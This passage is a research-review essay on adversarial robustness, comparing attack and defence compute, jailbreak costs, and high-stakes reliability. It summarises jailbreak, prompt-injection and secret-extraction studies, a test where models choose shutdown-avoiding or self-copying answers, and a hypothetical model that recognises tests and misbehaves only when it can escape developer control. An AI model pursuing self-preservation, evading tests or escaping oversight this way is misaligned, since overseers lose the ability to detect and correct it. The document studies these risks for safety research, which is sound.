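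Comparisons within a family of open models avoid some of these problems. Canale cites earlier jailbreak research that found no relation between size and robustness within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found that the training procedure and data mattered more. To isolate the effect of scale in a commercial model, a developer would have to train several sizes on the same attacks, switch off the filters, and test each size with attacks not used in training.

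## Robustness measured as the cost of an attack

Researchers who tested several sizes of a commercial model with its filters switched off would still have to decide how hard to attack them. A model that resists ten steps of GCG may fail after a hundred, so calling it robust is incomplete without saying how strong an attack it withstood. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against skilled people with a given set of tools, and researchers can similarly rate models by how much effort a successful attack takes.

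For a given model and a given kind of attack, robustness is a relation between three quantities:

$$A=F(p,\,D)$$

Here A is what the attacker must spend to reach a desired success rate p when the defender has already spent D on protection. The spending can be computation, queries, money or hours of expert work.

A customer choosing between two chatbots can ignore D. If breaking chatbot X costs $1,000 and breaking chatbot Y costs $200 at the same success rate, X is the safer choice. But if X's developer spent a hundred times as much on protection as Y's, a fivefold gain is a poor return, which matters to anyone forecasting the next few years.

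The success rate matters too, because two models can rank differently at different rates. Howe and colleagues fitted a simple rule to their attacks, in which the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) grow as a power of the attacker's compute:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

ρ (rho) is the attack success rate, κ (kappa) is the compute spent, and the constants a and b differ between models. At a 2% success rate, the odds are 1 to 49. An attacker who wants 50% must raise the odds 49-fold. That takes 49 times as much compute if a is 1, but 49², or about 2,400 times as much, if a is 0.5. Two models that cost the same to attack at 2% can therefore differ 49-fold at 50%.

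When Howe and colleagues attacked undefended Pythia classifiers with GCG, extra compute generally helped the attacker less against larger models on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, model size made little difference. With BEAST on Spam, extra compute helped more against larger models.

### When both sides spend more

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues took the copies of each model that they had saved during adversarial training. For each copy, they plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender had spent on training so far. Each model size gives one curve. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples, and a power law becomes a straight line:

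$$A=k\,D^{s}$$

The slope s is the exponent. With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles their spending forces the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 at every model size in the study, and the defender fared even worse against an attack that the training did not include.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. If a defender spends 100 times more, the attacker must spend √100, or 10, times more to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also spends 100 times more is therefore spending ten times what that rate requires. By the odds rule with a equal to 1, the odds of success rise from 1/49 to 10/49, so the success rate rises from 2% to about 17% even though the model is harder to break.

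A slope gives the rate of growth but not the total compute, so absolute figures are also useful. The original training of the largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² operations. Adversarial training with 0.001% of that compute takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and an attack on one email with a millionth of it takes about 2 × 10¹⁶. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 200 seconds for the defence and 20 seconds for the attack.

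The defender spends compute once to protect every future email, but the attacker must spend it again on each one because GCG computes a separate ending for every text. An attacker who accepts a 2% success rate should also expect to try about 50 emails before one gets through. An attack that works on many inputs would need to be computed only once, but these experiments did not include a search for one.

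### When defence could overtake

As the models grew, the curves shifted up, meaning that attackers needed more compute against the same defence, and to the left, meaning that defenders needed less compute for the same protection. Canale's later analysis of the same training runs fits the leftward shift, since the compute needed for robustness rose more slowly than the compute needed for the original training. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the shift continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

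A made-up example shows how much depends on that condition. The attacker's and defender's compute are both measured as shares of the model's original training compute, so that a bigger model does not look harder to attack merely because it takes more compute to run. The slope is 0.5 at every size. When the defender of the smallest model uses 1 unit, the attacker needs 0.1, and this starting level triples with every tenfold increase in model size.

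| Size relative to the smallest model | Attack cost if the defender spends 1 | Attack cost if the defender spends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 81 |
| 100,000 | 24.3 | 243 |

If the defender uses 1 unit of resources, attacking takes more resources than defending once the model is a thousand times its original size. If the defender uses 100 units, the model must be a hundred thousand times its original size, because the slope is still 0.5 and heavy use of resources brings diminishing returns.

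The result is very sensitive to how fast the starting level rises. If it grew by 20% instead of tripling with each tenfold increase in size, the defender who spends 1 unit would need 13 tenfold increases to overtake, rather than three. The Pythia models span a little more than three tenfold increases. A trend measured over that range can establish the direction of the shift, but it is not enough to predict reliably whether defence overtakes at a size anyone will build.

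The curves also hold only if the attacker keeps using GCG. An attack that needs less compute would lower every curve. Finding training examples with less compute would move the curves to the left, and Howe and colleagues point to methods that might do this. They also note that larger models are more capable and so more attractive targets. If a successful attack becomes ten times as valuable while the compute it needs only triples, attackers have more reason to try.

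### Why a fixed attack budget misleads

Most safety tests of chatbots allow the attacker a fixed number of tries and report the success rate. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, one model writes a defamatory article about a public figure on the first request and another does so on the tenth. A test with ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. Classical computer security avoids this problem by measuring a system's work factor, the computation needed to break it.

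Their alternative, the risk-compute curve, plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded within each step limit against the average compute used per request. Suppose each step uses 1 unit of compute and half of the requests succeed on the first step. The curve starts at 50% risk for 1 unit. If half of the remaining requests succeed on the second step, the risk rises to 75%. The average compute is then 1.5 units rather than 2, because the attacker stopped after one step on the requests that had already succeeded.

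Two numbers summarise a curve. The first is the compute at which risk reaches 50%, the measure used in the earlier comparison of Qwen2.5 sizes. The second, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total compute. It is higher for attacks that succeed early, and it is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. Against the version of Tulu 3 trained on example conversations, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, so the first measure is infinite for both, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's.

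Which of two models is harder to break can depend on how much compute the attacker uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the PAIR attack against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version of it with extra safety training. The ordinary model was harder to break at low compute, but the safety-trained one was harder at high compute. After ten steps, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary model and 75% against the safety-trained one. A tester using only low compute would therefore have picked the model that was less robust to a longer attack.

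The compute an attack needs also depends on the request. Against the safety-trained model, JailBroken's ready-made disguises needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment, the hardest category of harm, as on cybercrime, the easiest. An average over categories would therefore overstate how well the model resists cybercrime requests.

An attacker may not have to run the search on the target model. The researchers computed GCG suffixes on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and sent them to Qwen3 with 8 billion. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, and further computation barely raised that rate. This low limit helps the defender, but up to that limit, the computation needed for the search depends on the size of the small model, not the target.

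Some of the compute figures are inconsistent. The formulas include a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens per step, which takes roughly 32 trillion operations. Yet the paper reports that JailBroken reached 50% on the smallest model with only 8.2 trillion in total. Correcting the figures might narrow the gap between attacks that need little compute and those that need a lot, at least on small models, where the judge would account for most of the total.

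Even the expensive attack cost little. A full GCG run covered 200 harmful requests in 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip, or at most three minutes per request. At a rental price of $1 an hour, that is at most 5 cents. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, which is sensible, but nobody is close to doing so on models of this size. Their own tests left out attacks designed around a particular defence, but they cite earlier work in which such attacks beat 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences were originally reported to have failure rates near zero.

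### Spending compute on the answer

Defenders can also use more compute when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps against attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models from OpenAI. They did no adversarial training for the tasks.

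In one set of tests, Zaremba and colleagues had the model solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model that tried up to 25 times and learned from its failures. The researchers varied both the attacker's resources and the length of the model's reasoning. More attacker resources raised the success rate, but at any fixed level of resources, more reasoning lowered it towards zero.

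A little reasoning sometimes left the model more vulnerable than no reasoning. When the attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, probably because the model needed some compute to follow the attacker's instruction. With further reasoning, they succeeded less often.

Longer reasoning also protected a model reading web pages that contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED", cutting the attack success rate to zero in most settings. More reasoning helped on nearly every task even against an attacker who could directly adjust the numbers inside the model's input, which ordinary users can't do, but a large enough attack still worked.

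Forty human testers then tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules. They kept going at each of five reasoning levels until they had 20 successful prompts, without knowing which level they faced.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

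The attacker's work roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But with 20 successes per level, the averages are uncertain by about a fifth either way if attempts succeed independently, so the middle three levels can't be told apart. The table also doesn't list the compute used at each level, so we can't tell how much extra compute the defender needed for the doubling.

More reasoning did not help against every attack. When another language model reworded harmful questions, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often produced a question that OpenAI's rules allow the model to answer. In those cases, answering was correct and the reworded question was not an adversarial input. The researchers compare the problem to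 a legal system, in which longer deliberation helps a judge apply the law more reliably but does not fix a badly written law.

Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning uses extra compute on every question, including the great majority that come from ordinary users. But it usually improves ordinary answers too, so not all of that compute should be counted as spent on defence. It also gives attackers a new option, persuading the model to think less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini, though it had much less effect on o1-preview. Developers can detect such attacks because unusually short reasoning is easy to monitor.

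### When longer reasoning helps the attacker

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit, they made it answer immediately.

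Wu and colleagues then changed what counted as a failure. Zaremba and colleagues had judged only the final answer, which assumes that the attacker can't see the reasoning, but many open models show it. The table gives Wu and colleagues' examples, where a higher figure means the model resisted more often.

| Attack | Model | What they judged | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
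| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | Final answer | 35% | 75% |
| Extracting a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | Final answer | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Final answer | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt injection | R1-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 90% | below 20% |
| Unsafe tool calls | Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | 100% | 87% |

The longest reasoning was 8,000 tokens in the last row and 16,000 in the others. When the researchers judged the reasoning itself, resistance to secret extraction also fell by about 60% for R1-Qwen-14B, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

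The explanation is simple probability. If each token carries at least a small risk p of being harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains a harmful one is at least

$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% in a text of 100 tokens and 80% in a text of 16,000. A longer text contains at least as many harmful tokens as its opening, so a decline in robustness was expected, but its size was uncertain.

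How much it matters if an attack succeeds only in the visible reasoning depends on the attacker's aim. A secret that appears there has leaked, and an attacker can use dangerous instructions found there too. In prompt injection, however, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer. A model that mentions the planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it has resisted the attack, but this test may still count it as a failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the steepest fall in the table is the least worrying in practice.

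Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk. Some models call outside tools while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect before the final answer can be checked. The last row of the table covers this case, although the researchers only simulated the tools with a prompt. In a public contest, attackers also got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

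### Why training decides whether reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues had less success with altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that even the most reasoning allowed in those tests cut the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They propose that answering-time compute adds more robustness the closer the attacked input is to the training data, because a model must make sense of an input before it can reason about what to do with it. Text planted in a web page is still ordinary text, but an altered image can corrupt what the model perceives before any reasoning starts.

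To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three similar models that answer questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had a little (FARE) and one had a lot (Delta2). In one example, the prompt asked for the shape of a ball, and the attacker changed the image to make the model answer "cube". As a crude way to use more compute, the researchers repeated a sentence that described the ball correctly, up to five times. They averaged the number of steps the attack needed over 12 combinations of picture and question.

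| Model | Change of up to 16/255, no sentence | Change of up to 16/255, five repeats | Change of up to 64/255, no sentence | Change of up to 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light (FARE) | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy (Delta2) | Not broken in 100 | Not broken in 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

With the larger limit and the same few extra words, the attacker needed about one more step against the model without adversarial training and 38 more against the heavily trained one. The benefit of each defence therefore depends on how much of the other the defender already uses. With the smaller limit, which is closer to its training, the lightly trained model also gained clearly.

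A change of 64/255 is eight times the usual limit in image research, and it can alter the picture's content. By the time the attack on Delta2 succeeded, it had turned the ball into something like a cube, so "cube" may have been a fair answer. Repainting an object is much harder for an attacker than adding faint noise, but some of the successes with changes this large are probably not errors by the model.

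McDonald and colleagues also tested whether size could replace adversarial training, by comparing models' accuracy with and without written reasoning on 200 images altered to fool other models. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model with no adversarial training, 9.5 for the one with light training and 11 for the one with heavy training. Two much larger models without adversarial training, Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion), gained 5 points and 0.5 points. Size evidently did not replace adversarial training here. The differences among the three smaller models are weak evidence by themselves, because 3 points on 200 images is six images.

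The hypothesis explains why reasoning helps against some attacks and not others. Visible reasoning creates a separate problem, because adversarial training doesn't stop an attacker from reading a secret that a model has written in its reasoning.

### Hours of expert work

Outsiders can measure how long skilled people need to break a commercial chatbot's safeguards, even though they can't see what the developer spent or count the operations in an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asks its experts to find universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found one in every system they tested. But for requests related to biological misuse, the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A government statement,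 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a rise from minutes to several hours.

Model size does not explain this large, rapid change. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team attributes it to companies' dedicated investment in protecting against a subset of misuse requests. For less protected kinds of request, the team needed only about 10 minutes. The time also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others. In 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

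Expert hours are a rougher unit than operations because they depend on who the experts are. A team that has broken ten models probably breaks the eleventh faster, so a rising time may understate the improvement. A universal jailbreak can also be reused. If an expert spends five hours on one and a thousand people then use it, that is 18 seconds of expert time per user. A defender who learns of the weakness can fix it, so the expert time per user also depends on how quickly they do.

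Dollar costs allow a more direct comparison. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where most of Howe's team worked, ran the same 1,500 attacks based on publicly known techniques against four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI lists their cost as above $14,200.

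That last figure is a lower bound for one deliberately basic search method. If one in 2,000 such attacks worked on those models, a search of 1,500 would still fail almost half the time.

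## Reliability on average and reliability when one failure is disastrous

A developer can tolerate one attack in 2,000 getting past a customer-service chatbot if each success costs the company a few cents. The same rate would be unacceptable in software that controls a chemical plant. Worst-case performance matters more when a single error can do more harm.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano defined the easier setting in a 2021 post, *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. For the situation to count as low-stakes, AI systems must also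 be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people.

Christiano turned this into a formula. Up to a constant factor, the system's total loss compared with an aligned one should be at most

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. Suppose ρ is $1 and k is 100. Over a million decisions, the limit is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision, so the limit on the average loss shrinks the longer the system runs. But if one decision can cost a billion dollars, the limit for 100 million decisions is a million billion dollars, which offers no protection. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano only argues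 that something similar should hold.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the harder setting. It has an ordinary measure of performance, but some failures are catastrophic, and the goal is to avoid even one of them in use.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm in that world if people cannot understand the steps.

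*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raised the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average capabilities. The broader proposal is that scale makes models reliable enough for low-stakes settings but not for high-stakes ones. On this view, a larger model will fail less often, whether it fails because it lacks an ability or because it has the wrong aim, but someone who looks for a failure will still find one.

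### What one failure in 100,000 amounts to

A system that fails on one input in 100,000 is 99.999% reliable. If people use it 100 million times, it will fail about 1,000 times. Someone who tries 100,000 random inputs will find at least one failure with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\Big)^{100{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

and with 300,000 tries the probability is 95%.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in 100 million uses | Chance of at least one | Random tries for a 63% chance of finding one |
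|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | practically certain | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | about 10% | 1 billion |

Moving from the top row to the middle row cuts harm by 99% in a low-stakes setting but changes almost nothing in a high-stakes one, because at least one disaster is still nearly certain.

Testing on random inputs becomes impractical long before it can establish the reliability in the bottom row. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

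A guided search needs far fewer tries. If hints such as the model's gradients lead to inputs 100 times as likely to fail, 1,000 tries give the same 63% chance of finding a failure as 100,000 random ones. A searcher who has found a failure can also reuse it, so the failure rate on ordinary inputs no longer limits the damage.

The table therefore covers only failures that happen by chance. If an outside attacker chooses the inputs, the harm depends on how hard it is to find one that makes the model fail. A model that chooses when to fail could never fail in testing and still fail when the harm would be greatest.

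### Do abler agents become more dependable?

The proposal expects scale to reduce chance failures, and AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are a good place to check this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran every task five times.

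One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. Suppose one agent solves 60% of the tasks every time and the rest never. Another solves every task in three runs out of five. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, while the second could fail on anything.

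Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the assistant tasks. Consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Larger models were generally better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their success rate. They also generally coped better with disturbances and broke fewer rules.

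An agent that fails every task every time has a perfect consistency score of 1, so a less consistent agent can be better. This may explain some of the small models' advantage. The same effect appears in *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test in which agents reconstruct circuits by experimenting on their pins. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each had very similar scores in two runs, but only because they scored near zero both times. Much stronger models were not dependable either. Without hints about the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of 18 tasks in both runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6.

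For a user, the share of tasks that an agent solves every time is more useful than consistency, and there is evidence that more capable models do much better on it. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the causes of faults, with three runs each. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher for Sol. The share solved in some runs but not all was between 32% and 36% for Luna and 7% or 8% for Sol. The share solved in all three runs must therefore have been at least 26 points higher for Sol, so most of its improvement was in reliability.

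These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Rabanser and colleagues measured whether an agent behaves consistently, while the fault-finding study measured whether it keeps succeeding. Together they moderately support the claim that average reliability improves with ability, though more slowly and unevenly than benchmark accuracy suggests. Neither study found reliability close to a high-stakes standard, and even Sol switched between right and wrong on about one case in 13.

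Average accuracy can also hide failures that depend on wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models answer a question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another with the same meaning, while their overall accuracy barely changes. Nobody chose those phrasings to cause errors, but someone who wanted an error could keep rephrasing a question to look for one.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

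A developer who cannot run a billion tests might still estimate how often a model will fail in a billion uses. An ordinary test records a pass if the model refuses a harmful request, but the same request may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer if someone sends it again. To make such an estimate, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance, called the elicitation probability.

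They then look at the most dangerous requests in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. They found that it tends to follow a power law:

$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-s}$$

The constants c and s come from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the left side by the same factor. Here is a made-up example in which the first two rows come from a test and the rest are forecasts:

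| Requests | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The exponent of ten falls from 6 to 4 in the test, so each later row multiplies it by two thirds. A developer who saw only the 1,000 test requests would probably have recorded no failures.

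Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, since they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests.

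The method also worked on choices that seem more like motives. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, then gave the same model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. This fits the idea that rare failures follow similar patterns whatever causes them, although a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what a model would do in a real task.

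The largest forecast covered a thousandfold increase in requests, while companies handle billions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones and that nobody adapts their requests to the model. Their forecasts apply to many people drawing from the same pool of requests without learning from one another, but not to an attacker who learns from every refusal.

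### A filter that people tried to fool

Ziegler and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, studied attackers who learn. They had a language model continue short stories by one sentence and trained a classifier to block any sentence that injured a character. They counted any injury that got through as a catastrophe. The task was harmless, but it let them practise on failures that people easily recognise but programmers can't define exactly.

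The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 story excerpts. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed, and another language model paraphrased them. Finally, the contractors used a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. After each step, the researchers trained a new classifier with the added examples.

They also made the filter very cautious, blocking any sentence whose estimated chance of describing an injury was above roughly 0.2% (a threshold between 0.0017 and 0.0021). It rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but people rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, because the generator could write another sentence to replace a blocked one. A system that has to give one particular answer, such as a diagnosis, can't be this cautious without becoming less useful.

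| Time a contractor needed to find a missed injury | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed to find a failure. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would find 18 failures instead of 37. That helps if each failure does little harm, but not if a single failure would be disastrous.

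The training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random sample of 100,033 excerpts. The last one accepted about 74,000 excerpts, two of them with injuries, or one in 37,000. At that rate, 100 million accepted excerpts would include about 2,700 with injuries, but an estimate based on two failures is very uncertain, and the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 10,000. The test was too small to show a halving of the failure rate.

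Redwood Research's later assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, was harsher. It says the team fell well short of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, and that its first announcement was too positive. The classifier had barely learned from the attacked examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for testing to be harmless, although people had labelled most examples of this kind injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks, as Howe's text classifiers seem to have done with suspicious endings.

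One researcher also used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance of injury, below the strict threshold. The search took about 40 minutes. Finding a missed injury by reading random sentences would take about 100 hours (37,000 sentences at ten seconds each), so even this small amount of guidance made the search about 150 times faster.

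Ziegler and colleagues thought poor choices in the training could explain their result, so they did not conclude that adversarial training fails. The contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the team updated the classifier too rarely. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters. The team expected a larger one to do substantially better but to have the same basic problem, since even leading models fail to understand many things that people understand.

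Christiano had earlier explained why more searching may not be enough. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching would find 23 failures and a thousand years only 33, while untested situations would keep arising.

### Failures that a model chooses

A model with aims of its own could choose when to fail, and then neither random testing nor the resources an attacker needs would measure the risk. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of ten smart people who check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. The AI would probably find a harmful action that they miss. They can't estimate this risk from how often a random action would get past them, because the AI doesn't choose its actions at random.

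Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a real chance to escape its developers' control, which comes up once in 10 million uses. A million random tests would miss this behaviour about 90% of the time. If the model can also recognise a test, it could pass any number of them. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues would miss the behaviour too, because there would be no near misses among the tested requests to extrapolate from.

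Christiano distinguished failures in which a model is confused from those in which it competently pursues the wrong goal, and thought developers had a better chance of ruling out the second kind. Redwood gives a related reason for hope. Its classifier could let a description of an injury through because it didn't understand the sentence, a mistake that even a model trying its best might make. Taking over a data centre takes skill, so a model can avoid it by not attempting it. Small models lack the skill to fail in this way, so here scale creates the danger instead of slowly reducing it.

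The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, even if none has appeared in testing. It plans to calculate the rate from the model's internal workings, make that estimate hard to manipulate, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. If this worked, a developer could estimate the rate of a one-in-a-billion failure without running a billion tests. ARC says the plan depends on several components that have not yet been built.

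### High stakes without an attacker, and attackers without high stakes

The proposal ties high stakes to worst cases, but some high-stakes systems have no opponent. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Weather isn't chosen to exploit an autopilot's weaknesses, so an input that would crash the plane matters only in proportion to its chance of occurring. The target is therefore a very low average failure rate.

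Scale could in principle reach such a number, but it is a very long way off. The steepest gain among the DINOv2 image models was on pictures overlaid with circles, where a model with 48 times as many parameters made about 22% as many errors. If that pace held, going from one error in ten to one in a billion would take a model more than 10²⁰ times as large. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows how a steady improvement can be of little use when the stakes are high.

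A spam filter has the opposite combination. Each unwanted email wastes a few seconds, and thousands of spammers are trying to get through. Suppose the filter normally lets 1% of spam through, but every ten days somebody finds a trick that gets all spam past it, and the developer needs a day to retrain it. On average, 10.9% of spam gets through. A larger model that cuts the ordinary 1% to 0.1% lowers the total only to 10.1%, while retraining in half a day lowers it to about 6%. Christiano's definition works well here, since the losses are small and retraining limits them. But the claim that scale delivers average reliability fails, because the attackers decide what the average input looks like. Larger language models were also not reliably harder to attack on spam detection.

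Aviation engineers also reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous error in 1,000, together they will miss one in a billion. Three copies of the same model would tend to miss the same errors. Even when the checks are different, an attacker can look for an input that gets past all of them at once, and the one-in-a-billion rate then no longer holds.

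## Whether worst-case properties are a third category

Image classifiers, chatbots and spam filters do different jobs and fail for different reasons, but all do worse when somebody chooses inputs to make them fail. The division between competence and motivation did not predict this. There are at least five ways to respond: keep the two categories, add a third, add a second axis, stop treating robustness as a property of a model, or stop sorting failures and instead measure how much effort it takes to prevent them.

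Seven cases help compare these responses. In the first three, an image classifier misreads an altered photograph, a chatbot refuses a harmful request until someone rewords it, and an agent follows instructions planted in a web page. The next two, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and truthfulness (whether it avoids false answers), normally involve no attacker. The last two are a backdoor planted in a model and the security of ordinary software.

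### Two categories are enough

The simplest response is that robustness to attack is a competence that ordinary training doesn't reward. This view assumes that every failure is one of competence or motivation, and that scale improves only the abilities that training rewards. If it is right, adversarial training should supply the missing ability.

The best evidence for this comes from text experiments in which training mostly fixed only the failures it covered. Adversarial training protected Howe's classifiers against the attack used in training, but not reliably once the added tokens moved to the front. The backdoors Canale planted disappeared quickly only when the corrective examples contained the trigger.

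Image classifiers are harder to explain with only two categories, because they remain easy to fool even with the kind of attack they trained on. The fitted scaling law has a floor that neither larger models nor more training images would remove, so small size and too little data can't fully explain this weakness.

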